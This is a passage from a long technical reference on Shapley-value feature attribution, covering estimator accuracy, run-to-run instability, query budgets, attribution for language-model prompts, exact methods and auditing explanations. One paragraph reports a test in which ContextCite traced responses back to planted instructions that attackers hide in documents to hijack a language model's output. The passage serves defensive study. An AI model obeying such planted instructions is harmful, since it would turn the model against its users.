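On the four smallest datasets, they could compute how badly the best linear surrogate fits. For those with 8 to 12 features, the median misfit was 30% to 40% of the part of the answers that the surrogate explains. The corresponding ratio of noise to signal in the 12-feature simulation is about 2% by this reference's estimate, though the two ratios weight the masks differently. Even these small trained models therefore deviate from linearity by much more than the noise added in that simulation, relative to the signal.

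The trees had a maximum depth of four, so no interaction in these models involves more than four features. Pairing entirely removes the misfit from two-way interactions, so these models are a favourable test for it. Neural networks have no such limit on the size of interactions, so the gain from pairing could be smaller for them.

### Surrogates that can bend

Later methods reduce the misfit by replacing the linear surrogate with a more flexible one. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) introduced Regression MSR, which fits a function f to the model's outputs, computes the Shapley values of f exactly, and adds an estimate of the Shapley values of the remainder v − f. The tree version uses an ensemble of decision trees for f. To keep the correction unbiased, it divides the queries into ten parts, fits f on nine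 of them, uses the tenth to estimate the correction, and averages the results over the ten choices of held-out part.

They tested it on eight datasets. For datasets with fewer than 30 features, they used neural networks and computed the true attributions by full enumeration. For the rest, they used random forests and exact tree algorithms. At 40 queries per feature, Leverage SHAP's mean error was 3.4 times that of the tree version, KernelSHAP's was 6.5 times, and permutation sampling's was 11 times.

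These averages also hide large differences between datasets. Compared with Leverage SHAP, the tree version's error was about 280 times lower on NHANES, 2.5 times lower on Communities and only 1.1 times lower on Independent, and it was somewhat higher on a dataset of house prices. The models for NHANES, Communities and Independent are random forests, which a tree surrogate should be able to imitate well, but this can't fully explain the gains because the error was also 31 times lower on Adult, where the model is a neural network. (The ratios are calculated here from the published errors.) With few queries, the trees have too little data to learn from, and Witter and colleagues acknowledge that KernelSHAP is more accurate.

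*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) instead keeps the regression and adds products of mask entries to it. For instance, the term z₁z₂z₃ captures an effect that appears only when all three features are present. After the fit, the method divides each interaction's coefficient equally among its features to estimate the Shapley values.

Their main theorem is that KernelSHAP returns exactly the same estimates as a regression that includes all the pair terms, provided the masks come in complementary pairs and there are enough of them to fit those terms. The theorem generalises Mayer and Wüthrich's result to every model and explains why pairing helps so much in the table above. Pairing also saves queries, because fitting all the pair terms explicitly for 60 features would take at least 1,830 queries, whereas KernelSHAP can start from 61.

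A paired method thus gains only from terms that involve three or more features. Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on 15 explanation tasks with 8 to 101 features, using 30 inputs each and up to 20,000 queries. Third-order terms gave the lowest error on five of the tabular datasets, which have between 8 and 30 features. The improvement was modest on tasks with 60 or more features. Sixty features form 34,220 triples, more than the largest query budget, so the regression could include only a small selection of them.

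Regression MSR was the only competitor with comparable accuracy, but it did poorly on one synthetic dataset with 60 features. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that it had an advantage on the tabular tasks because all the models in those tasks were tree-based.

The image and text models in their comparison had at most 16 features, because computing the exact Shapley values required querying every mask, up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 of them. The text task used 14-word excerpts from film reviews. For larger inputs, all three benchmarks take their exact values from tree-based models. None of them measures KernelSHAP's error on a neural network with 60 super-pixels, which has too many masks to compute the exact values by enumeration.

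## Repeated runs on trained models

When exact attributions are infeasible to compute, researchers run the explainer several times on the same prediction, with new random choices each time, and measure how much the results differ.

If two runs estimate the same quantity and their results are a distance D apart, at least one result is D/2 or more from the true value (this reference's deduction). Agreement is less informative because all the runs can share the same bias, as with the fixed masks of run A in the house example.

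### Why measures of agreement conflict

The table gives three invented explanations of one prediction, each with the same total.

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.078 |
| C | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| D | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| E | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.072 |

The attributions from runs 1 and 2 are almost identical, with a distance of 0.0045 between the two lists, while those from runs 1 and 3 are 25 times as far apart. Yet runs 1 and 3 rank the features in the same order, and runs 1 and 2 have a Spearman rank correlation of 0, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The top-three lists from runs 1 and 2 share only feature A, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.2.

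The right measure of stability depends on the use. A bank that gives a rejected applicant three reasons needs the top three features to be stable, and small distances don't help if the reasons change. Rank correlation over all features can understate stability, because most features may have scores near zero, and their order is largely noise. Rank-biased overlap reduces this problem by averaging the overlap of the top one, top two, top three and so on, with more weight on the short lists. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) instead treats scores as tied if they lie within 1% of the full range of scores.

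### Five runs per prediction

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran KernelSHAP on four tabular datasets: German Credit with 16 features, Give Me Some Credit with 10, and a diabetes and an income dataset with 8 each. They trained decision trees, random forests, XGBoost models and two kinds of neural network, and explained each test input five times, which gives ten pairs of runs. Each run filled hidden features from 100 background rows, chosen in one of four ways:

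- Random sampling picks training rows at random.
- PredStrat picks equal numbers of rows from five bands of the model's predictions.
- CTE ("compress then explain") picks rows that together resemble the whole training set.
- K-Means replaces the training set with 100 weighted cluster centres.

With random sampling and the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, the top three features differed in 24% of pairs of runs on the income data, 28% on German Credit, 30% on the diabetes data and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. On all four datasets, the share of pairs whose distance exceeded the study's threshold rounded to 0%.

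The contrast is real but exaggerated, because the threshold for distance is looser than the one for the top three features, where any change counts as disagreement. The distance threshold is based on how far apart two explanations would be if each split a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random. On Give Me Some Credit, this gives a threshold of about 0.125 (calculated here from the published formula). Explanations that used 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from one that used the whole training set, so even a tenfold increase in typical error might not have exceeded the threshold.

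The instability affected first place as well as third. On Give Me Some Credit, the FT-Transformer's top-ranked feature differed in 43% of run pairs with random sampling and 32% with CTE. On German Credit and the diabetes data, it differed in only 4% to 7% of pairs.

The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, and no two of the five runs gave the same list of top three features for this applicant. The attribution of the credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, so at least one run was off by 0.035 or more. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

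### Too few masks or too few background rows

Three of the four datasets have only 8 or 10 features, so Hwang and colleagues had enough budget to evaluate every mask, and a shortage of masks can't explain the disagreement on those datasets. The fourth, German Credit, has 65,536 masks, and each run used at most 1,024 of them. Comparing runs with different numbers of background rows helps to separate the effect of too few masks from the effect of the background rows.

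| Dataset | Masks | Background rows | Run pairs with different top threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | All 256 | 100 at random | 30% |
| Diabetes | All 256 | All 313 | 0% |
| German Credit | Up to 1,024 of 65,536 | 100 at random | 28% |
| German Credit | Up to 1,024 of 65,536 | All 790 | 9–13% |
| Give Me Some Credit | All 1,024 | 100 at random | 49% |
| Give Me Some Credit | All 1,024 | 1,600 at random | 19% |

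(All rows are for the FT-Transformer, except that the 9–13% also covers the other neural network and two other ways of choosing rows.)

Using all the training rows removes the variation in the background. The disagreement then disappears on the diabetes data, but about a third to a half of it remains on German Credit, probably because of the random choice of masks, which the software's seed did not control.

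Because Shapley values are additive, using the same background rows for every mask gives the average of the attributions that each row would give as the only baseline. The random error from the choice of rows therefore shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, and adding masks does not reduce it.

Suppose that half of the baseline houses in the earlier example are suburban and half are central, and that they are otherwise identical. With a suburban baseline, area gets 50 and location 110. With a central one, area gets 60 and location 0, because the house being explained is central too. On average, both features get exactly 55. An analyst who draws 100 baseline houses and queries all 16 masks will find that location leads if more than half of the draws are suburban, and that area leads if fewer are. With 1,600 draws the random error is a quarter as large, but the leader is still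 a coin flip. (The example is this reference's own.)

In text, each word or word piece is a feature, so the number of masks soon limits how reliable the attributions are. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) finds that rankings are less stable for longer inputs on Yelp reviews and on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, as regression theory predicts. For a 100-word text, 25 masks are too few to determine 100 attributions. Even with 200 masks, the squared error from noise is about 19 times that with 2,000, by the half-density formula used earlier for the photograph (this reference's arithmetic). These figures are for LIME-style masks and independent noise, so they are only a rough guide to KernelSHAP.

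LIME has the same problem on tables and images, as its repeated runs in the tests of EAGLE showed.

### Near-ties

Whether an error changes the ranking depends on how close the features are. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a formula for how often two features swap places when the model is retrained:

flip rate = Φ(−Δ/σ),

where Δ is the average gap between the two features' importance, σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They compared the formula with 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. Where the gap was between half of σ and σ, the formula predicted a flip rate of 22.7%, and the observed rate was 22.9%. None of the 113 pairs with a gap above 3σ flipped. For the closest pairs the formula was too pessimistic, predicting 40% against an observed 18%.

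The same reasoning applies to reruns of an explainer on one model. If the gap is half of the standard deviation caused by sampling, 31% of runs put the two features in the wrong order, and two runs contradict each other 43% of the time. Reducing the share of wrong orders to 5% takes about 11 times as many queries, provided that the error falls with the square root of T. (This extension is this reference's own.)

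Near-ties may also explain why confident predictions can have unstable explanations. Hwang and colleagues found that on Give Me Some Credit, the feature rankings for several types of model were at least as unstable when the prediction was above 90% or below 10% as when it was between 40% and 60%. They suggest that the attributions for confident predictions are small and close together, so a slight change reorders them.

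### Retraining the model

Retraining can change an explanation even if the explainer makes no error, because the new model may use the features differently. Two explanations that disagree may then each be correct for its own model, in which case more queries will not make them agree.

Caraker and colleagues compared this effect with KernelSHAP's own variation on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 30 features and so 435 pairs of features. They explained one neural network 20 times with new background rows, then trained 20 networks and explained each one. A pair counts as unstable if its order flips more than 10% of the time.

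| What changed | Unstable pairs | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 background rows, redrawn 20 times | 47 (11%) | 0.03 |
| 200 background rows, redrawn 20 times | 18 (4%) | 0.02 |
| The network, trained 20 times | 380 (87%) | 0.28 |

Instability from the model reportedly outweighs KernelSHAP noise by about eight to one. Retraining is probably the larger cause of instability for this dataset, but several features of the study's design inflate the ratio or limit what it covers.

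The rankings are global, meaning each feature's score is its average absolute attribution over many inputs. Averaging cancels part of the explainer's noise, so the 4% and 11% probably understate how much the explanation of a single prediction would vary. The experiment varied the background rows but not the number of masks, so it doesn't measure the effect of using few masks.

Caraker and colleagues warn that the retraining figure includes more than the effect of retraining, because each seed also changed the split between training and test data, so the models were explained on different inputs. When they fixed the split for XGBoost, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. A correction of similar size for the neural networks would still leave retraining well ahead, but by less than eight to one. The 87% also includes some KernelSHAP noise, since the explanations of those networks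 also came from KernelSHAP.

Flips are also unusually likely in the breast cancer data. Two of the features, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, so a new network can easily rely more on one or the other. Their order flipped in 40% of cases after retraining and never when only the background changed. Correlation alone isn't enough to cause flips. In a dataset of Lending Club loans, the correlated features differed clearly in importance, and none of the pairs flipped.

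The ratio doesn't carry over to other datasets. Hwang and colleagues also varied the training seed and the explainer's seed separately, for single predictions. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, while rerunning the explainer caused more on the two larger ones, with about 45,000 rows each. Retrained models may vary less when the training set is larger, but four datasets are too few to show that size is the reason.

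### Stable explanations that are still wrong

K-Means is the clearest case of agreement without accuracy. It produced the most consistent explanations in the study by Hwang and colleagues, but for the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, its top three features differed from those of the full training set in 89% of cases, against 6% for random sampling and 16% for CTE. The full-training-set explanation uses all the masks and all the training rows, so it contains no sampling error. The 100 cluster centres define a different background, so K-Means consistently estimates a different quantity from the one most users think they are computing.

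An amortised explainer, a network trained on existing attributions to predict new ones directly, can have a similar problem. Rerunning it normally gives the same result, including any errors it has learned. Yang found such a network more faithful to the model than KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but less faithful than estimators that needed more computation.

Stability within a single run is even weaker evidence. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues explained models that make predictions from several linked database tables, treating up to 140 columns as features. They used a fixed baseline and ran KernelSHAP with 3,000 masks. To check convergence, they plotted how much the attributions changed between successive checkpoints and looked for the curve to flatten. They did the same for permutation sampling, with hourly checkpoints.

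This check is too lenient for a running average. The change between consecutive checkpoints shrinks as 1/t, where t is the number of checkpoints so far, but the error shrinks only as 1/√t. After 100 checkpoints, a typical error is therefore about ten times the latest change (this reference's derivation). The curve would flatten long before the order of close columns was settled.

In Levi-Yosefi and colleagues' results, KernelSHAP and permutation sampling ranked the lower columns differently on several tasks, even after both had passed the check. They attribute this to differences in how the two methods estimate, but both are supposed to converge on the same Shapley values, so the disagreement suggests that at least one had not reached them. One possible cause is sampling error among columns with nearly equal values. Another is that the regression, as published, applies the KernelSHAP weights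 to masks already drawn in proportion to those weights. If the software does this too, its estimates can converge on values other than the Shapley values when columns interact. Reruns with new seeds would help tell these causes apart, because they would expose sampling error but not a wrong weighting.

### Instability and the information threshold

None of these rerun experiments compares disagreement between runs with an information threshold. Hwang and colleagues compare it with randomly perturbed rankings, and Caraker and colleagues use a fixed flip rate of 10%. Karakaya and Ercetin do calculate a threshold, but only for invented formulas, so their simulations don't show that a lack of information is what makes explanations of trained models unstable.

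The results for Give Me Some Credit do not fit that description well. Each explanation used all 1,024 masks with 100 rows each, or 102,400 queries, while naming three of ten features takes only 6.9 bits (this reference's arithmetic). The leading features still changed from run to run. Within each run, every mask used the same 100 rows, so the masks shared the errors from those rows and the errors did not average out. Karakaya and Ercetin instead assume a memoryless channel. A theory could treat the choice of rows as part of the channel, but a threshold based only on the number of queries would not account for these shared errors.

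A test on heart-rhythm data with 278 features comes closer to the sparse setting. Hwang and colleagues gave each run 1,024 masks and had the software keep ten features. Naming ten out of 278 takes 59 bits, or 0.06 bits per mask, and Wainwright's formula for the Lasso gives about 123 measurements. With more than eight times that number, two runs still shared only about five of their ten features, and their top threes differed in 78% to 84% of comparisons. (The thresholds and the estimate of five shared features are calculated here.)

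This result shows that a budget well above a sparse-recovery threshold need not produce a stable list on a trained model, but it doesn't refute the theorems. KernelSHAP's masks are not the independent normal weights that Wainwright assumes, the background rows changed between runs, and the list's length of ten was a software setting, not a property of the model. If the tenth and eleventh features are nearly tied, the list will change even if the theory describes exactly sparse attributions well.

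A direct test would hold the model and the background fixed and vary only the number of masks. With a deterministic model, the outputs would then contain no random noise, so the calculated information would depend on the assumed prior for the attributions and on how the analyst models the misfit. The analyst would have to make both choices before the reruns to avoid adjusting them until the threshold matched the observed failure point.

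## Setting a query budget, and what more queries do not fix

The entropy bounds are too low to use as a query budget, and the worst-case guarantees are too high. The formulas whose estimates fall in between depend on the misfit, which an analyst can learn only by querying the model, so a practical budget starts with a pilot run.

### A budgeting procedure

1. State the target. Decide whether the explanation should name the top few features or give every feature a value, which quantity the values should estimate, and how precise they have to be.
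2. Count the entropy of that target and divide it by an optimistic number of bits per query. A smaller budget is hopeless, though a larger one may still fail.
3. Run a pilot. Fit the surrogate to most of the pilot masks and measure its squared error on about 50 others. Query a few masks twice as well, because any difference between identical queries is noise and not misfit.
4. Calculate T from the measured error. If T is unaffordable, merge features into larger groups and start again.
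5. Choose a fit that matches the target. The Lasso suits a short list, and KernelSHAP or Leverage SHAP with paired masks suits Shapley values. Least squares on half-density masks suits Banzhaf values.
6. Repeat the run with new seeds for both the masks and any background rows.
7. Report T, the baseline, the mask distribution, the fit, the held-out error, an interval for each value and the differences between runs.

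For least squares on half-density masks, the error formula used earlier for the photograph gives the budget in step 4:

T = d + 1 + 4σ²Q²/W².

Here σ² is the combined variance of noise and misfit, and W and Q are defined as in BayesLIME's formula. Q is above 1.96 when several 95% intervals have to hold at once. The term d + 1 counts the queries needed to tell the features apart, and the other term counts those needed to average out the residual. The formula treats misfit as independent noise of constant size, so the reruns in step 6 also check the intervals.

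The held-out error in the pilot includes the error of the pilot fit. For least squares on T₀ masks, it overstates σ² by a factor of about 1 + d/(T₀ − d − 1), which is 2 for 200 features and 400 masks. (The procedure, the formulas and the example below are this reference's own.)

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method has built-in assumptions that users rarely see, so they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. For masking methods, these assumptions include what it means to hide a feature, which baseline replaces it and how the analyst samples the masks.

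### Two hundred words or ten sentences

Suppose a user wants to know which parts of a prompt with 200 words in ten sentences led a language model to its response. Masks delete words or whole sentences, and each query returns the log-odds of the original response, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. Suppose also that, in the pilot, the residual standard deviation is 1 for both words and sentences, and the standard deviation of the surrogate's predictions is 3. By the Gaussian formula, each answer carries about 1.66 bits.

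The table assumes that ten words or three sentences matter and that attributions lie between −4 and 4. It also assumes that the user wants 95% confidence that every estimated attribution is within 0.25 of its true value.

| | 200 words | 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Possible masks | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 1,024 |
| Bits to name the relevant features | 54.3 | 6.9 |
| Fewest queries to name them, by entropy | 33 | 5 |
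| Queries for the Lasso, by Wainwright's formula | 116 | 16 |
| Bits to give every value | 800 | 40 |
| Fewest queries to give every value, by entropy | 482 | 25 |
| Queries for least squares, by the formula above | 1,059 | 515 |

With 1,100 queries, the user can search for the top ten words at twice the Lasso's threshold and repeat the search three times. Estimating values for all 200 words takes nearly all the queries in one run, leaving too few for a second. For sentences, two runs of 515 queries would take more queries than covering all 1,024 masks. Querying every mask is therefore better, and it gives exact Shapley values if the model is deterministic.

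Grouping reduces the number of queries less here than you might expect from the drop from 200 features to 10, because most of the queries are needed to average out the residual. Halving the residual would cut the budget for word values from 1,059 queries to 416. Pairing each mask with its complement may halve the residual if most interactions involve only two words.

Small budgets make grouping necessary. With 150 queries, least squares cannot fit values for 200 words, but it can estimate values for the ten sentences to within about 0.48. However, a sentence's value may hide two words with opposite effects. Critical resolution is a poor guide to how far to merge features, because it allows many more features than a regression can fit.

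### How language-model attribution keeps budgets small

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse regression to trace a response back to sentences in the documents that accompany a question. For each query, it deletes a random half of the sentences and records the log-odds of the original response. It then fits a Lasso to the results. Because the response stays fixed, the measurement avoids the randomness of generating new text. In one example, 32 queries were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

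Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify the small number with sparse recovery theory, in which the number of queries needed grows like k·log d. By Wainwright's more specific formula, 32 queries are just enough for 98 sentences if three of them matter, but five relevant sentences would need about 52 (this reference's arithmetic). The default budget therefore relies on attributions being very sparse. When they deleted sentences one at a time, few deletions changed the response's probability by a factor of two or more, which supports this assumption.

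The ContextCite paper measures faithfulness in two ways, using the language models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, whose contexts averaged between 32 and 166 sentences. The first measure is how far the response's log-probability falls when the top one, three or five scoring sentences are removed. The second is the rank correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the model's actual probabilities on new random masks. In the paper's plots, ContextCite with 32 queries matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity, and larger budgets of up to 256 queries could improve it further.

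One test of ContextCite used planted instructions, which attackers hide in a document to take over the response. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. For Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 machine-optimised ones. The paper's main text reports more than 95%, which matches only the Llama result. These attacks favour sparse regression because a single sentence determines most of the response.

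The same paper compares ContextCite with KernelSHAP using the Lasso for both, which makes the comparison close to a fair test of mask distributions. The sentences ContextCite identified with its uniform masks were more influential, especially at small budgets, so its advantage there does not come from sparsity alone. The test measured only the effect of deleting the top sentences, so it doesn't show which method estimates Shapley values better.

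On a question-answering benchmark, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found lower rank correlations for word-level attributions than for sentence-level ones. They suggest two reasons: a response may depend on many words, and words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. In the budgeting formula, stronger dependence means a larger σ, so the assumption above that words and sentences have equal residuals probably makes the query budget for words too small.

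Redundant sentences are another problem. If five sentences state the same fact and any one suffices, deleting one has no effect, so leave-one-out gives each a score of zero. A half-density linear fit gives each 1/16 of the total effect, and the Shapley value gives each 1/5 (this reference's calculation). Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend testing the surrogate on held-out masks before trusting it. But half-density masks remove all five copies together only once in 32 queries on average, so a small held-out set may miss the surrogate's error in that case.

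In *TokenSHAP*, Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024) have the model write a new response for each mask and measure its similarity to the original response by the words the two have in common. They query every mask that hides a single token and a random fraction of the remaining masks. A token's score is the average similarity when the mask keeps it minus the average when the mask hides it. If they query every mask, this difference equals the token's Banzhaf value, not the Shapley value the method is named after.

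Setting the budget as a share of all possible masks works only for very short prompts. In the paper's accuracy test, results with random masks did not improve on those at lower sampling ratios until the ratio reached 0.4, which is 409 queries for a 10-word prompt but 419,430 for a 20-word prompt (this reference's arithmetic). The published pseudocode also takes a minimum where it needs a maximum, so as printed it never draws the random masks.

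To test faithfulness, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and compared the scores of the inserted words with those of the original words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model rated the words directly and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should have no gap on average, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap may reflect chance or the scoring scale. Sampling the model's responses also adds noise, and a paraphrase with the same meaning counts as a change.

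Later work has extended both the sparse approach and leave-one-out. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) includes a version of ContextCite's regression for individual tokens, with the same Lasso penalty and fewer queries than tokens. ProxySPEX uses larger budgets to capture interactions. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by scoring groups of sources before individual ones and using smaller proxy models. In the 200-word prompt, testing its ten sentences and then the 40 words of the top two would take 50 masked queries instead of 200. This shortcut fails if the important sentences are redundant with each other, because the first stage would discard them.

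### When the model's internals are available

The query limits apply to black-box access. An analyst who can read a model's weights or formula may be able to calculate the effect of many masks at once.

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a neural network's Shapley values. To bound feature i's value, the algorithm starts with all sets of the other features and calculates, layer by layer, the smallest and largest change that adding i could cause. If the range is too wide, it splits the sets by whether they contain a particular other feature and bounds each group separately.

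In this reference's own house example, adding area raises the price by 40 to 60, so its Shapley value lies in that range. Splitting the masks by location gives two groups, each with half of the Shapley weight. Area always adds 60 in one group and 40 in the other, so its value is exactly 50, and the algorithm never has to split the masks by age or door colour.

The bounds are exact before any split for a linear model, but the number of splits can still grow exponentially with d for a general network. Boetius and colleagues report that the algorithm handled much larger problems than earlier exact methods did on tabular and image benchmarks. It could therefore help provide exact values for large inputs beyond tree-based models, which the simulations above had to rely on.

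Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, deal with models whose answer to a mask is a product of one factor per feature, or a weighted sum of such products. If keeping feature j multiplies the answer by uⱼ and hiding it multiplies the answer by 1, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) · ∫₀¹ Π (1 − t + t·uⱼ) dt,

where the product runs over all features except i. The variable t is the probability of keeping each other feature, and averaging over all t reproduces the Shapley weights. The expression inside the integral is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a weighted sum over selected values of t, gives the exact integral with d/2 values, rounded up.

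In the house model, floor area times the rate per square metre is such a product. Its baseline value is 200. Keeping the house's own area multiplies this by 1.2, and keeping its own location multiplies it by 1.5. A single evaluation at t = ½ gives 200 × 0.2 × 1.25 = 50 for area and 200 × 0.5 × 1.1 = 110 for location. These numbers are again this reference's illustration.

On a survival model with 396,065 features, the exact calculation took about five minutes on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of 10⁻⁶ per feature reduced this to 0.36 seconds. The method covers decision trees, Cox survival models, several kinds of regression and some kernel methods, but not general neural networks, which lack the required structure. The guarantee doesn't cover rounding error or the error from using a finite set of background rows, which can still reorder the top features.

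### Limits that remain with exact attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Their results apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline answer, and linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. Shapley values have both properties. The theorems also assume a moderately rich class of possible models, which neural networks easily provide.

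A model with one feature shows how this can happen (the example is this reference's own). Suppose the model returns 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at the input of 1. Completeness fixes the attribution at 1, whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases slightly beyond 1. A loan applicant therefore can't use the attribution to find out whether a slightly higher income would help, but can find out by querying the model at 1 and 1.01. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise conclude that, once the user has defined a task, repeatedly evaluating the model can outperform more complex attribution methods.

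A defender of attribution can reply that Shapley values are meant to divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline among the features, not to predict the effect of a small change. The theorems also show that failure is possible, but not how often it happens with trained models. ContextCite's scores on new masks are evidence that attributions can predict a model's behaviour when the analyst tests them on the same kind of masks used to fit them.

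*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that per-feature attribution fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The problem is therefore not limited to highly non-linear models, where the paper argues that the failure of linear explanations is unsurprising. Attribution to groups can succeed on these simple functions, which is a reason to attribute to sentences rather than words even with unlimited queries.

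Caraker and colleagues prove that if retraining produces two equally good models that rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to both models and still place one feature above the other. More queries make this disagreement clearer but don't resolve it. A user who cares about one fixed model can use that model's ranking, and a user who needs one ranking for all the models can treat the two features as tied.

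Even an exact explanation is limited in how much it reveals about the rest of the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider a recipient who knows only that the model belongs to some class, such as decision trees. The prediction for an input narrows this class to models that give the same answer for that input, and the explanation narrows it further. They call an explanation informative if this further narrowing lowers the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in the class can fit random labels.

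By this standard, Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow trees. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative for those with small gradients and low curvature. Roughly, a very flexible model can match the required explanation at one input and still behave in almost any way elsewhere. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such restrictions on a model or certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

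This definition is demanding. A nonzero Shapley value for income rules out every model that ignores income, but the remaining models may fit random labels just as well. Knowing that the model uses income may still help someone understand a single loan decision, but the result counts against using the same explanation to predict how the model will treat other applicants.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function meant to imitate the whole model, and measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity). An explanation with a shorter program than the model must differ from the model on at least one input, because identical functions have the same shortest program. Rao also shows that, for functions whose output changes at a limited rate, the complexity of an accurate explanation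 can grow exponentially with the number of features.

From this he argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The best reply is in his own results, where he also proves that a local explanation can be much simpler than a global one and remain accurate in the region that matters. An attribution for one prediction isn't meant to replace the model everywhere. The basic theorem also doesn't establish how large the error is or whether it affects any realistic input. Karakaya and Ercetin distinguish Rao's question of whether a simple, accurate explanation exists from their own question of whether masked queries can find it.

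### What an outside auditor can check

So far we have assumed that the analyst wants an accurate explanation, but a company explaining its own hiring or lending decisions may prefer one that makes its model look fair. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study how much data an outsider needs to detect explanations that don't match the model.

The auditor sees n randomly drawn cases, each with the model's yes-or-no decision and the company's explanation. Each explanation is a region around the case and a simple rule meant to reproduce the model's decisions there. The auditor wants to estimate the share of cases whose rule is wrong too often within its region. The auditor can't choose new inputs, so the only evidence about a region comes from other cases that happen to fall inside it.

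The crucial quantity is the locality λ, the probability that a random case falls inside the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditor there is some model and explainer for which the number of cases has to grow almost in proportion to 1/λ. With fewer, the auditor's estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third. They also give an auditing method for which, up to logarithmic factors,

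1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases are enough. Here γ is the error rate at which a rule counts as bad, ε₁ is the relative tolerance on that rate, and ε₂ is the tolerance on the estimated share of bad explanations.

Regions can be very small when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear rule on a ball-shaped region is wrong at least a sixth of the time, unless the region contains at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is fewer than one case in a billion. For regions that small, the constants in the proof give a minimum of about 84,000 cases at tolerances of 0.01, for the least favourable model and explainer (this reference's arithmetic).

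The framework includes LIME and gradient methods but not Shapley values, which have neither a region nor a rule. The claim that real explanations have tiny regions is based on the spheres and an argument about images, not on measurements of λ. Default LIME for tables is an exception. It is hardly local, so its implied region is large, which makes a mismatch easier to detect.

*XAudit* (2022) reports more encouraging results for auditing: explanations considerably reduced the average number of queries in its experiments. But it studies a different task, in which explanations help an auditor examine the model, and it leaves approximate or incorrect explanations to future work.

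An auditor who can query the model on inputs of their own choosing escapes the bound. To check one explanation, they can draw inputs from its stated region and count how often the rule and the model disagree. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 queries estimate the disagreement rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many features there are. Shapley values require a recalculation instead, and the earlier permutation-sampling bound of 5,904 queries for one value applies here too. (Both applications are this reference's own.)

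These results affect what a right to explanation can achieve. Günther and colleagues cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as an example of such a right, and doubt that current post-hoc explanations are suitable for it without additional information. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that, in typical high-dimensional settings, applicants can't verify the explanations they receive even if they pool them along with the decisions. They call for an independent auditor with greater access to the model, and stress that an explanation that passes their test may still mislead in other ways.

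A company can choose among correctly computed explanations even when an auditor has access to the model. For the German Credit applicant whose top three features changed in every run, a lender could rerun KernelSHAP until the list looked harmless. Fixing the budget, baseline, background rows and seeds before the decision would prevent this and let an auditor reproduce the explanation exactly. The auditor would also need proof that the model available for testing is the one that made the decision.
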